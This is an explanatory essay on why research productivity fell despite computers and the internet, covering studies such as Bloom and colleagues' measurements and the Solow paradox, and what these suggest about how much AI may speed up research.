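# Why computers and the internet did not measurably speed up science, and what that implies for AI research

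## Better tools and falling research productivity: the record

Research productivity is the amount of progress per unit of research effort. Progress means improvement in some outcome, such as a country's economic output, the density of computer chips or the yield of a crop. Effort is roughly what a country, industry or firm spends on research, adjusted for wages. Between 1950 and 2020, researchers gained computers, statistical software, email, online journals and search engines. By the usual measure, US research productivity was far lower in 2020 than in 1950.

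People disagree about what this record implies for artificial intelligence (AI). Some take it as a sign that AI will not sharply speed up research, including AI research. Others say that productivity would have fallen further without the earlier tools, or that AI is a different kind of tool because it can do the researcher's own work. Both sides use much the same measurements, most of which come from four economists.

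### From desk calculators to search engines

In 1950 most researchers did their sums by hand or on a desk calculator. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computer performance has since improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Most of that improvement came after a break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), put average growth in performance from 1940 to 2001 at 55% a year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton 2023) showed that the cost of computation kept falling fast in this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

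Computers were of little use to psychologists or physicians who could not program until software packages became available. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Wil Dixon and colleagues began a statistics package called BMD in about 1961 and released it the next year. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work because it wanted medical research to benefit from computers, as Dixon recalled in an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2012). By 1975, nearly 600 organisations used a rival package, SPSS, according to IBM's *SPSS 50 years of innovation* (2018). Users still had to share a mainframe, often by feeding it punched cards. Versions for personal computers arrived around 1985. A historian who reviewed one for the American Historical Association called the first impression "exhilarating" because one could now enter data, check them and run cross-tabulations in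 a single session at one's own desk, without competing for a terminal at the computer centre.

Email spread from a few connected laboratories in the 1970s to most universities by the mid-1990s. Physicists began sharing drafts of their papers through an online archive in 1991. The US National Library of Medicine put its index of medical papers on the web as PubMed a few years later, and Google Scholar followed in 2004. By 2020 a researcher could find and read within minutes a paper that in 1950 might have required a library visit or a letter to its author.

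### How economists measure research productivity

The central study is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by four economists then at Stanford and MIT. It first circulated as a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which sets out the method case by case. The method rests on one line of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

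Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, both of which can be observed at least approximately. This calculation shows how much productivity changed, but not why. The economists wanted to measure it because many models of economic growth assume that it stays constant. If it did, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at, say, 2% a year forever, and a permanent increase in their number would permanently raise the growth rate.

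Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentage terms, except in the medical cases, where they count new drugs or years of life saved. They define an idea as something that raises the outcome by a fixed proportion, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They concede that this definition is convenient, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

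For the economy as a whole, the outcome measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A factory that makes 5% more goods with the same workers and machines has raised its total factor productivity by 5%. A better process shows up in this figure, and so can a new, more valuable product that costs no more to make. The economist Matt Clancy warns in a review of the evidence, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, that the figure can also change for reasons unrelated to innovation.

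Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, for which they use the average income of US men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. If that wage is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people and buys nothing or employs 60 and spends the other $4 million on computers, microscopes and chemicals.

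Measuring research effort by spending has the advantage of weighting people by their market pay. If a field hires its best candidates first and weaker ones later, the later hires earn less and add less to measured effort. Equipment spending belongs in the total because it is a research cost. If a laboratory replaced half its assistants with machines, a head count would make it look twice as productive, even if its total spending had not changed.

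Why divide by a wage, though, when some of the money buys machines? The reason lies in the growth models that the study sets out to test. Let A stand for the level of technology and R for the real resources that go into research, people and equipment together. Suppose that each unit of resources adds a fixed amount α to technology:

yearly increase in A = α × R

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, and multiplying and dividing by the wage w changes nothing:

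growth rate of A = (α × w / A) × (R / w)

The last term, R / w, is effective researchers, and the term before it is research productivity. In these models wages rise in step with technology, so w / A and research productivity both stay constant. If the economists had adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of wages, research productivity would have appeared to fall even if the models were exactly right, because a richer economy spends more on everything.

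As Clancy explains, the benchmark of constant productivity therefore already assumes that tools improve. As an economy advances, the same number of effective researchers has better equipment, such as faster computers, larger libraries and online archives. A laboratory's spending on computers counts as effort, while any gain in what a dollar of computing can do for research counts towards productivity. So if computers had become cheaper and better and nothing else about research had changed, measured productivity should have risen.

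### The US economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues compare total factor productivity growth, averaged by decade, with national spending on "intellectual property products", a category in the official accounts. This category is mostly research and development, but also includes software, books, music and films.

Research effort on this measure rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort. If growth had held steady, productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 23; slower growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. The paper's summary table gives a slightly faster decline of 5.3% a year. At that rate, productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to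 keep growing at the same pace.

Research productivity fell over the decades in which computers and the internet spread, except in the 1990s, when it rose slightly from the decade before because growth in total factor productivity increased by more than research effort did. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research effort rose. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, it fell by a factor of eight.

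The size of the decline depends somewhat on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If they do, doubling their number will less than double the flow of ideas, and duplication explains part of the apparent fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.75, and found that productivity fell by 4.1% a year, halving every 17 years.

More recent figures show no recovery, at least in industry. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) reports that total factor productivity growth in US manufacturing fell to near zero over 2010–2022.

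### A worked case: computer chips

National totals might mislead, because research could stay just as productive on each product while the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. To test this, the economists looked at single products. Their best-known case is computer chips.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pace that chip makers treat as a target. This equals growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously, and the economists assume that the rate held from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the skilled wage. Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold over the same period.

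If effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity that year is 35 ÷ 1 = 35. In 2014 growth is still 35% but effort is 18, so productivity is 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9. Productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If each effective researcher in 2014 had been as productive as one in 1971, transistor counts would have doubled about every 40 days.

Only part of that spending went into packing transistors. At Intel, semiconductors accounted for 75% of patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When the economists counted only the share of each firm's research that they could tie to semiconductors through its patents, research productivity still fell by a factor of 8, compared with 26 under a broader count.

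Bloom and colleagues argue that chip research ran into milder obstacles than research in the whole economy, even though its productivity fell faster, by 6.8% a year. They measure how much research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in technology. The fall is about 0.2% for chips, where productivity fell 7% a year while technology improved 35%. It is more than 3% for the economy, where productivity fell 5% a year while technology improved 1.5%. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry added so many researchers and the technology improved so much, though each improvement made the next only a little harder.

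### Crops, medicine and firms

The other cases mostly point the same way, with some exceptions. The table gives a selection from Bloom and colleagues.

| Outcome | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 |
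| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | 11 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | up 1.3% a year | none |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | down 5-fold | 20 |
| Cancer deaths, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | 116 |
| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | down 25-fold | 10 |
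| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 3.8-fold | down 9-fold | 6 |

Crops make a clean test because corn today is much the same product as corn in 1960. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at a fairly steady 1.5% a year. The increase in research effort ranged from less than twofold to more than 20-fold, depending on the crop and on whether pesticide and herbicide research is counted. Research productivity fell except in cotton, where it rose if that research is counted.

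In medicine, the simplest measure is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, which has shown little trend since 1970 while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Productivity had dropped 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Since some drugs matter more than others, the economists also estimated the years of life saved as deaths from cancer and heart disease declined. Research spending is hard to separate by disease, so they measured effort by counting publications or clinical trials. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006, the figure was just over one. Yet productivity in cancer research had risen from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. The publication counts are weak evidence about the effect of tools, because if word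 processors and online databases made papers easier to write, the count would rise without any increase in effort.

The last data set covers US firms listed on the stock market since 1980. It is the broadest and the crudest, because it treats growth in sales, market value, employment or revenue per worker as a sign of new ideas, though firms can grow for many other reasons. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, sales growth per effective researcher fell ninefold. The economists had left out decades in which a firm shrank. When they included those firms and set a minimum growth rate of 1%, the fall was still nearly eightfold. Between a tenth and a quarter of firms, depending on the sample, went against the trend. Clancy would not find the firm data convincing alone, but gives them some weight alongside the other cases.

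The pattern also appears outside the United States. Clancy describes work by Boeing and Hünermund that found a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that research productivity fell in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but rose in information services in some countries.

### What the record leaves to explain

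None of these yardsticks counts scientific papers as an achievement. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish production, the volume of research output such as papers and patents, from progress, the advance in knowledge or technology that it brings. The yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress has no such obvious count. Before geologists understood that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of further papers on cooling could have replaced the theory of plate tectonics. A tool can thus raise production a great deal and progress hardly at all. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues use the term, concerns progress, though economists disagree about how well total factor productivity and the other yardsticks capture it.

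People who forecast the effect of AI usually talk about a speed-up, the factor by which progress is faster than it would be with the same effort but without the tool. If a laboratory reaches a result in five years and would have needed ten without the tool, at the same spending, the speed-up is two. The historical series don't measure this, because they compare the 2000s with the 1960s. Measuring the speed-up from computers would require comparing the 2000s with a version of the 2000s in which researchers had no computers, which nobody has observed.

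In *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find*, a VoxEU summary of their results for general readers, Bloom and colleagues allowed that research might be at an unusually hard stretch that will soon end, as believers in revolutionary AI hope, but added that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future." Leaders of AI companies, meanwhile, have predicted a century of scientific progress within a decade. Seventy years of computers, software and networks brought no lasting rise in measured research productivity, which raises the question of how much of a rise to expect from AI.

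## The view that AI will repeat the pattern of earlier tools

Some sceptics expect AI to do for research roughly what computers and the internet did, which by the usual measure was not enough to stop research productivity from falling. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Research tools improved enormously between 1950 and 2020.
2. Research productivity did not rise over those decades.
3. AI is like the earlier tools in the respects that matter.
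4. So AI will not sharply speed up research.

Nobody disputes that the tools improved, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues support the claim that research productivity did not rise. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI is like earlier tools. A sceptic has to explain why better tools failed to raise productivity and show that the same cause would keep AI from raising it.

The conclusion has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that AI will speed up research less than its users report. A scientist may finish an analysis in one day instead of five, but the field won't advance five times faster if analysis was a small part of the work, or if the result is one more paper that few people read. The strong version is that AI will not speed up research at all. If users report a tenfold gain and the true speed-up is threefold, the weak version is correct and the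 strong version is false, because science still moves three times as fast as before.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, apply something like the weak version of this view to the whole economy. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they expect economic growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10–15 years, well short of the 10% or more that some people at AI companies predict. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar argument about AI research, that AI does help to build better AI but this will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

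Others doubt AI because they remember what salespeople promised about earlier tools. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp, who edits the journal *Science*, reviews 30 years of technology that was supposed to save universities money and labour, including online journals, Photoshop for scientific figures, accounting systems and electronic health records. Each let people do more, but cost a lot and needed extra staff. Thorp sees the same happening with AI, and asks enthusiasts who say this time is different, "Why would the whole history of technology suddenly change?" At *Science*, software that detects altered images improves the papers, but people still have to read its reports and deal with the problems it finds.

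Most of Thorp's examples come from teaching and administration, and the complaint is about cost, so they offer little evidence about discovery. But the question is typical. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is less about the technology than about how to interpret the history of technology.

### More papers without more progress

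Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growth in scientific production is part of the reason progress has not sped up, which would explain why better tools might leave progress unchanged. The number of papers has soared, and research spending in the seven countries that spend the most rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021. Yet progress has been flat or slowing by several rough measures, such as how disruptive papers are and how recent the work behind Nobel prizes is. They call this mismatch the production-progress paradox.

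Their explanation starts with the limit on how many papers a scientist can read in a year. In a small field, a researcher can skim most new papers and may notice an odd but promising one. When there are far more papers than anyone can read, researchers rely on those that are already famous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that a large volume of new papers entrenches the most-cited ones and keeps newer work from joining them. Authors then have good reason to stay close to accepted ideas, since a paper that departs from them will probably go unnoticed.

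Career incentives have the same effect. Universities can count papers and grants but not progress, so they hire and promote by volume. The Nobel-winning physicist Peter Higgs said that he would not be considered productive enough to get a job in modern academia. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers increasingly concentrate on molecules already known to be important, at the expense of riskier experiments.

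Narayanan and Kapoor compare tools that speed up the production of papers to extra lanes on a highway where the delay is at a toll booth. More cars reach the booth, but no more get through per hour. In science, the booth would be readers' attention and institutions' willingness to reward unusual work. Taken literally, the comparison implies that these tools leave the pace of science unchanged, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to slow it, because extra papers also make new ideas harder to notice. They think Google Scholar, which was supposed to help, already steers attention towards well-known papers.

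They also expect AI to add mistakes, as earlier software did. A 2016 study found errors from the spreadsheet program Excel in one in five genetics papers. Excel had, for example, changed the gene name Septin 2 to the date 2 September. Machine learning, the older branch of AI that finds patterns in data, has led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Peer reviewers rarely look at code, so such errors can last for years while other researchers build on them.

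They argue that even correct answers could slow a field down if nobody understands them. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. Making these predictions more accurate would not have led them to the simpler theory that the planets circle the Sun. AI models that predict well could likewise keep a wrong theory in use for longer. The mathematician William Thurston described a different danger. He proved most of the leading theorems in the theory of foliations, a branch of geometry, in papers that others found hard to follow. Students stopped entering the field, although many interesting questions remained, because he had already proved the results that would have earned them credit.

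In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan told the offices of two US senators that paying scientists to adopt AI faster would be "pushing on a string", because researchers who can use it well already do. In their essay, they favor tools that find errors in papers or help people understand results, and they concede that AI could speed up science if institutions rewarded such work. They also acknowledge that their argument may not hold in every field.

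A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI that is much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders they criticise have very different future systems in mind. The objection is stronger against some of their points than others, because better AI would make fewer errors and might explain its results, but would not by itself change how universities hire or give people more time to read.

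### Whether easy discoveries have run out

Narayanan and Kapoor are not convinced by the common explanation that research productivity has fallen because researchers made the easy discoveries first. People have often declared a science nearly complete just before a revolution in it, as they did with physics in the 1890s. New fields also keep appearing, such as molecular biology, computer science and climate science, and each has easy discoveries of its own. They think the explanation accounts for at most part of the slowdown within a field.

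If discoveries are getting harder to make, earlier tools may have helped a great deal without fully offsetting the added difficulty, and a much stronger tool might more than offset it. The sceptical argument is stronger if discoveries are not getting harder, because the problem is then how people organise science, which will limit AI too.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own reply to the low-hanging fruit explanation assumes that earlier tools helped discovery. They write that new fields appear partly because better instruments and accumulated knowledge let researchers reach further. On their account, badly organised institutions wasted some or all of the gain. This supports the weak conclusion better than the strong one, because institutions that wasted most of the gain from one tool might waste less of the gain from another.

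A sceptic can also accept the low-hanging fruit explanation and still expect modest results. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, that represents research as apple picking. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. Returns then fall sharply because the remaining apples are out of its reach.

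### The slow steps in biomedicine

Biomedical research has another source of delay: many of its steps take months or years however fast anyone reads, writes or calculates. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers two AI systems that *Nature* had just published, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Both took hours over work on literature, hypotheses and data that would occupy a research team for weeks or months, and Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Blekhman accepts all this, but argues that most projects spend their time waiting for something else:

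| Step | Time it takes, according to Blekhman |
|---|---|
| Getting a grant | 12–18 months from submission to award; most proposals need years of revision and resubmission |
| Recruiting people for a clinical study | years, and longer for people with rare characteristics |
| Breeding mice with the right genes | many months; longer if the disease appears only in old animals |
| Ethics and safety approval, data agreements | many months |
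| Peer review | months to find reviewers; revisions can take years |

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, and reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 50 of them, or 5%. An AI system that does this part 100 times faster cuts the 50 days to half a day, so the project takes 950.5 days, a saving of just under 5%. This is an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. Blekhman gives the 5% as an illustration, not a measurement, and the share must vary a lot between fields, since some, such as mathematics, don't involve slow physical work like breeding mice.

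Blekhman's most telling example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman counts only one of the six parts of its system, drug design, as AI. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the reorganised laboratory, not from the AI. That seems right, but the example also shows that some of the delays in the table come from organisation rather than biology. Once a laboratory removes those delays, drug design takes up a larger share of the total time, so faster design is worth more.

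The calculation also covers only how long a project takes, not how often it succeeds. If AI picked better drug candidates, a laboratory could make more discoveries with the same number of slow experiments. Whether AI picks better candidates is an open question. One reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin's developers had compared its ranking of candidates with the preferences of experts. The reader suggested that a better test would be to run some lower-ranked candidates in the same experiment and see whether they succeed less often.

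### Computers, electric motors and the productivity statistics

Economists had a similar argument about the whole economy in the 1980s. In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014), Solow was pointing out that productivity growth had slowed in every country that went through what people felt to be a technological revolution. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

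Paul David, an economic historian, saw three possible explanations. The statistics might fail to capture what computers had achieved, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the economy might be in a long transition, with the benefits still to come. David favoured the last explanation because something similar had happened with electricity.

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, yet by the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the mechanical power in US manufacturing. Factories had grown up around steam or water power, which drove the machines through heavy shafts and belts. Owners who bought electric motors at first used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines, an arrangement called group drive that left the factory much as it was. Later, under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so owners could do without the shafts,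 put up lighter single-storey buildings and place machines in the order of the work. But unit drive paid off mainly in new factories, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still worked.

Productivity growth in US manufacturing sped up in the 1920s as factories electrified. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Besides electric motors, the causes included cheaper power from regional utilities and a 50–70% rise in real industrial wages over a decade, which changed how firms hired and used workers. The end of mass immigration from Europe had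 helped to raise those wages.

Computers had not spread far through the economy when Solow complained about them. By David's figures, they provided about 0.6% of the services that firms got from all durable equipment in 1979, 5% in 1985 and 14% in 1990. By the late 1980s they had spread about as far as electric power had spread through factories by the early 1900s. Like factories that adopted group drive, firms that adopted personal computers changed little about how they organised work, though their letters and reports improved.

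Fernald and Wang's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (2015) reports that US output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and more than twice that from 1995 to 2003, before growth fell back to roughly its old pace. They trace the rise first to the makers of computers and related equipment, then to the industries that used it heavily. Retailers and others had to reorganise before they benefited. By the early 2000s they had largely done so, and the remaining gains were smaller.

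Some economists doubt that even this rise owed much to the use of computers. Acemoglu and colleagues compared manufacturing industries that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Excluding the industries that made computers, they found that the heavy investors had a small advantage in output per worker in the late 1990s, which faded after 2001 and had gone by 2009. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because employment fell faster than output. If computers were cutting costs, output should normally have risen, since cheaper products sell more. The gains may have been larger outside manufacturing, which their data did not cover. Krugman looked at growth over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. The usual explanation is that official figures miss free benefits such as online video, but they also missed much of the benefit of better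 sanitation and cleaner air.

AI has so far followed the early part of this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026) finds only small effects on national productivity and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% of whom saw no measurable effect on their firm's productivity over three years. In the same article, Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists who measured research productivity, says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years.

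Frey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, he expects AI to raise productivity less than even the computer did, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Scientific publishers already complain of a new bottleneck. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, people have to check AI-generated papers so carefully that publishing has become slower and more expensive.

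### What the delay predicts for laboratories

Optimists can reply that motors and computers brought large gains only after people had rebuilt their organisations, so a lack of gains in the first years of AI proves little. This is a fair argument about the economy, but it works less well for research, because researchers were among the first to have computers. If delay were the only explanation, research productivity should have recovered within several decades. Its slight rise in the 1990s is poor evidence that researchers were working better, because much of the economy's faster growth came from making computers and using them in business.

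Perhaps laboratories never went through the equivalent of unit drive. They bought computers, but grant cycles, approval procedures and journals stayed the same. Blekhman thinks that AI will benefit science only when institutions change these, and wants funders to decide on proposals within four weeks and journals to publish papers within two. This would be much harder than rebuilding a factory, because a factory owner could put up a new building and keep the profit, whereas the head of a university laboratory doesn't control the funder, the ethics board or the journal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that science is not a market and copes badly with technological shocks.

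If this is right, AI should speed up research first where one organisation controls most of the steps, as Capable does. AI companies are an even clearer case, since they fund their own research, breed no animals and need no journal's approval to use a result, so a sceptic has to identify other slow steps there. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them because of poor data and never changed course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. The researchers conclude that better AI will bring dramatic returns if people can easily remove the remaining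 bottlenecks, but that the overall speed-up will be small if many stubborn ones remain.

The comparison with electricity does not show which of these will happen. David warned against using it as a forecast. It showed that disappointment in 1990 was premature, but not that a surge had to follow. Someone who explains every year without gains as part of the delay can never be proved wrong. When the gains from computers did come, fast growth lasted only about eight years. Firms that had reorganised kept their higher output per hour, but it went back to growing slowly. A laboratory that followed the same path would work faster after reorganising around AI and would stay faster, but it would not keep speeding up.

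## The view that tools offset a rising difficulty

Research productivity can fall even when tools help, if problems get harder faster than the tools improve. People who take this view accept the measurements but think that without computers and the internet, progress would have slowed more than it did.

Economists who expect growth to slow often say that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2014), in *The Next Age of Invention*, replied that better tools let researchers build taller ladders. In the 19th century, improved microscopes let scientists discover that germs cause disease. New knowledge then leads to new technology, including better instruments, in what Mokyr calls a virtuous circle. In a later article, *Building Taller Ladders* (Mokyr 2018), he counts fast computing as a complete break with the past, partly because scientists can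 now simulate processes whose equations they cannot solve exactly.

Mokyr expects technology to keep advancing at "breakneck speed", but taller ladders alone don't guarantee that, because the remaining fruit might be higher still. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, supports his view with the example of oil. Texas drillers around 1900 could dig a hole and strike oil. Later drillers had to go deeper, but they had better drills, and the predicted peak in world production never came. By the measure that Bloom and colleagues use, research tools did not keep ahead of rising difficulty as drills did.

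### Why research might get harder

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) suggested another reason for rising difficulty, besides the using up of easy discoveries. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he points out that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers may have more to learn before it can add anything. He calls this the burden of knowledge.

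Innovators in his model can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. Suppose a field takes six years to master, and the knowledge in it then doubles. A student who learns no faster can study for twelve years, which leaves 28 years of a 40-year working life for research instead of 34. Or the student can master half the field in six years and need colleagues for any problem that involves the other half. Both choices reduce what one person can achieve alone, which tends to slow growth.

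If Jones is right, innovators should be starting later, specialising more and working in larger teams. He found that, over time, inventors became older at their first invention and less likely to switch fields, and shared each patent with more co-inventors. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008) reports that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were much less productive when young than their predecessors a century earlier, and did not make up for it after middle age. This decline in early output closely tracks the age at which people finish their doctorates.

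Other data show the same trends. The average age at which US researchers won their first grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008). Wuchty and colleagues found that teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering over the second half of the 20th century. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with multiple authors rose from 19% to 57%, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84.

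Each trend could have another cause, though. First grants may come later because more people compete for them. A late start may also matter less than it seems. Among 13,680 professors in Quebec, Gingras and colleagues found that output rose steeply until about 40, then more slowly until 50, and that the most active professors kept up their output until retirement. Teams may have grown because laboratories share expensive machines, because people who were once only thanked are now listed as authors, or because email and cheap flights made it easier to work together. The last explanation would weaken team size as evidence of rising difficulty, since email is one of the tools in question.

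### What happened when Soviet mathematics became available

The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed three economists to separate the burden of knowledge from these other causes. Soviet mathematicians had been largely isolated because they needed official approval to travel or publish abroad. They were far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and less so in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis. When their work became widely available around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong, whereas email and flights became cheaper for mathematicians in every subfield.

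In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) compared papers from the 20 years before and after the Soviet Union's collapse, excluding any with a Soviet author. The average team grew from 1.34 to 1.78 authors in subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated the extra growth at 8%. Authors in the Soviet-strong subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised.

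Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. This is evidence against the explanation that Soviet émigrés caused the pattern by competing for jobs and space in journals. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes a related finding that generalist mathematicians had more impact than specialists before the Soviet collapse and less afterwards.

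This is good evidence that researchers respond to new knowledge as Jones predicted. It doesn't show that they achieved less as a result, because the Soviet papers also gave them new ideas to build on. And 8% is a small part of the growth in teams, most of which happened in both groups of subfields.

### What it costs to change fields

If reaching the frontier takes years, researchers who move to a new field should do worse for a while. Research has found such a "pivot penalty" among scientists and inventors, whose new work has less impact the further it is from their earlier work. A reviewer who evaluated this research for The Unjournal (2025) praised the data but said the penalty might have other explanations, such as the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer.

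Some of the penalty has little to do with lost expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are at a disadvantage even before they have built up much expertise. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. The letter doesn't change what the applicant knows, so much of the disadvantage probably comes from admissions committees' doubts. But those admitted are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work, which suggests that the missing training matters too.

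Specialists are also cited more in biomedicine, where researchers who are one standard deviation more specialised receive about 26% more citations per paper, according to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*. The benefit shrinks with experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports a similar pattern for productivity. The most productive scientists switch topics less than others in their first dozen years and more than others later. This fits Jones's account if a new topic is easier to learn for someone who already knows a lot. The overall rise in switching fits less well, since Jones found that inventors switched fields less often, but both can be true because a scientist can take up a new topic without leaving a specialty.

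Taken together, the evidence for a growing burden is fairly strong. Nobody has shown how much of the fall in research productivity it explains.

### Measured productivity as a net figure

If tools help and problems get harder, measured productivity shows only the difference:

change in research productivity = gain from tools − rise in difficulty

US research productivity fell by 5.1% a year between the 1930s and the early 2000s. If, for example, tools added 1% a year beyond what laboratories paid for them, difficulty must have risen by about 6.1% a year. Over the whole period, tools would have doubled what a given amount of effort could achieve, while rising difficulty would have cut it roughly 85-fold, leaving the 41-fold net fall that Bloom and colleagues measured.

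An equation for growth shows what follows from this:

growth rate of A = T × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and T is the quality of tools. If T doubles, the same effort yields twice as much growth. The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do. The exponent β measures how fast research gets harder as technology improves. In the example, difficulty rose by 6.1% a year while technology improved by about 1.5%, so β is about 4, which means each 1% improvement in technology makes the next about 4% harder.

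For growth to stay steady, better tools and more effort must together just cancel the rise in difficulty, which gives:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of T + λ × growth rate of S) / β

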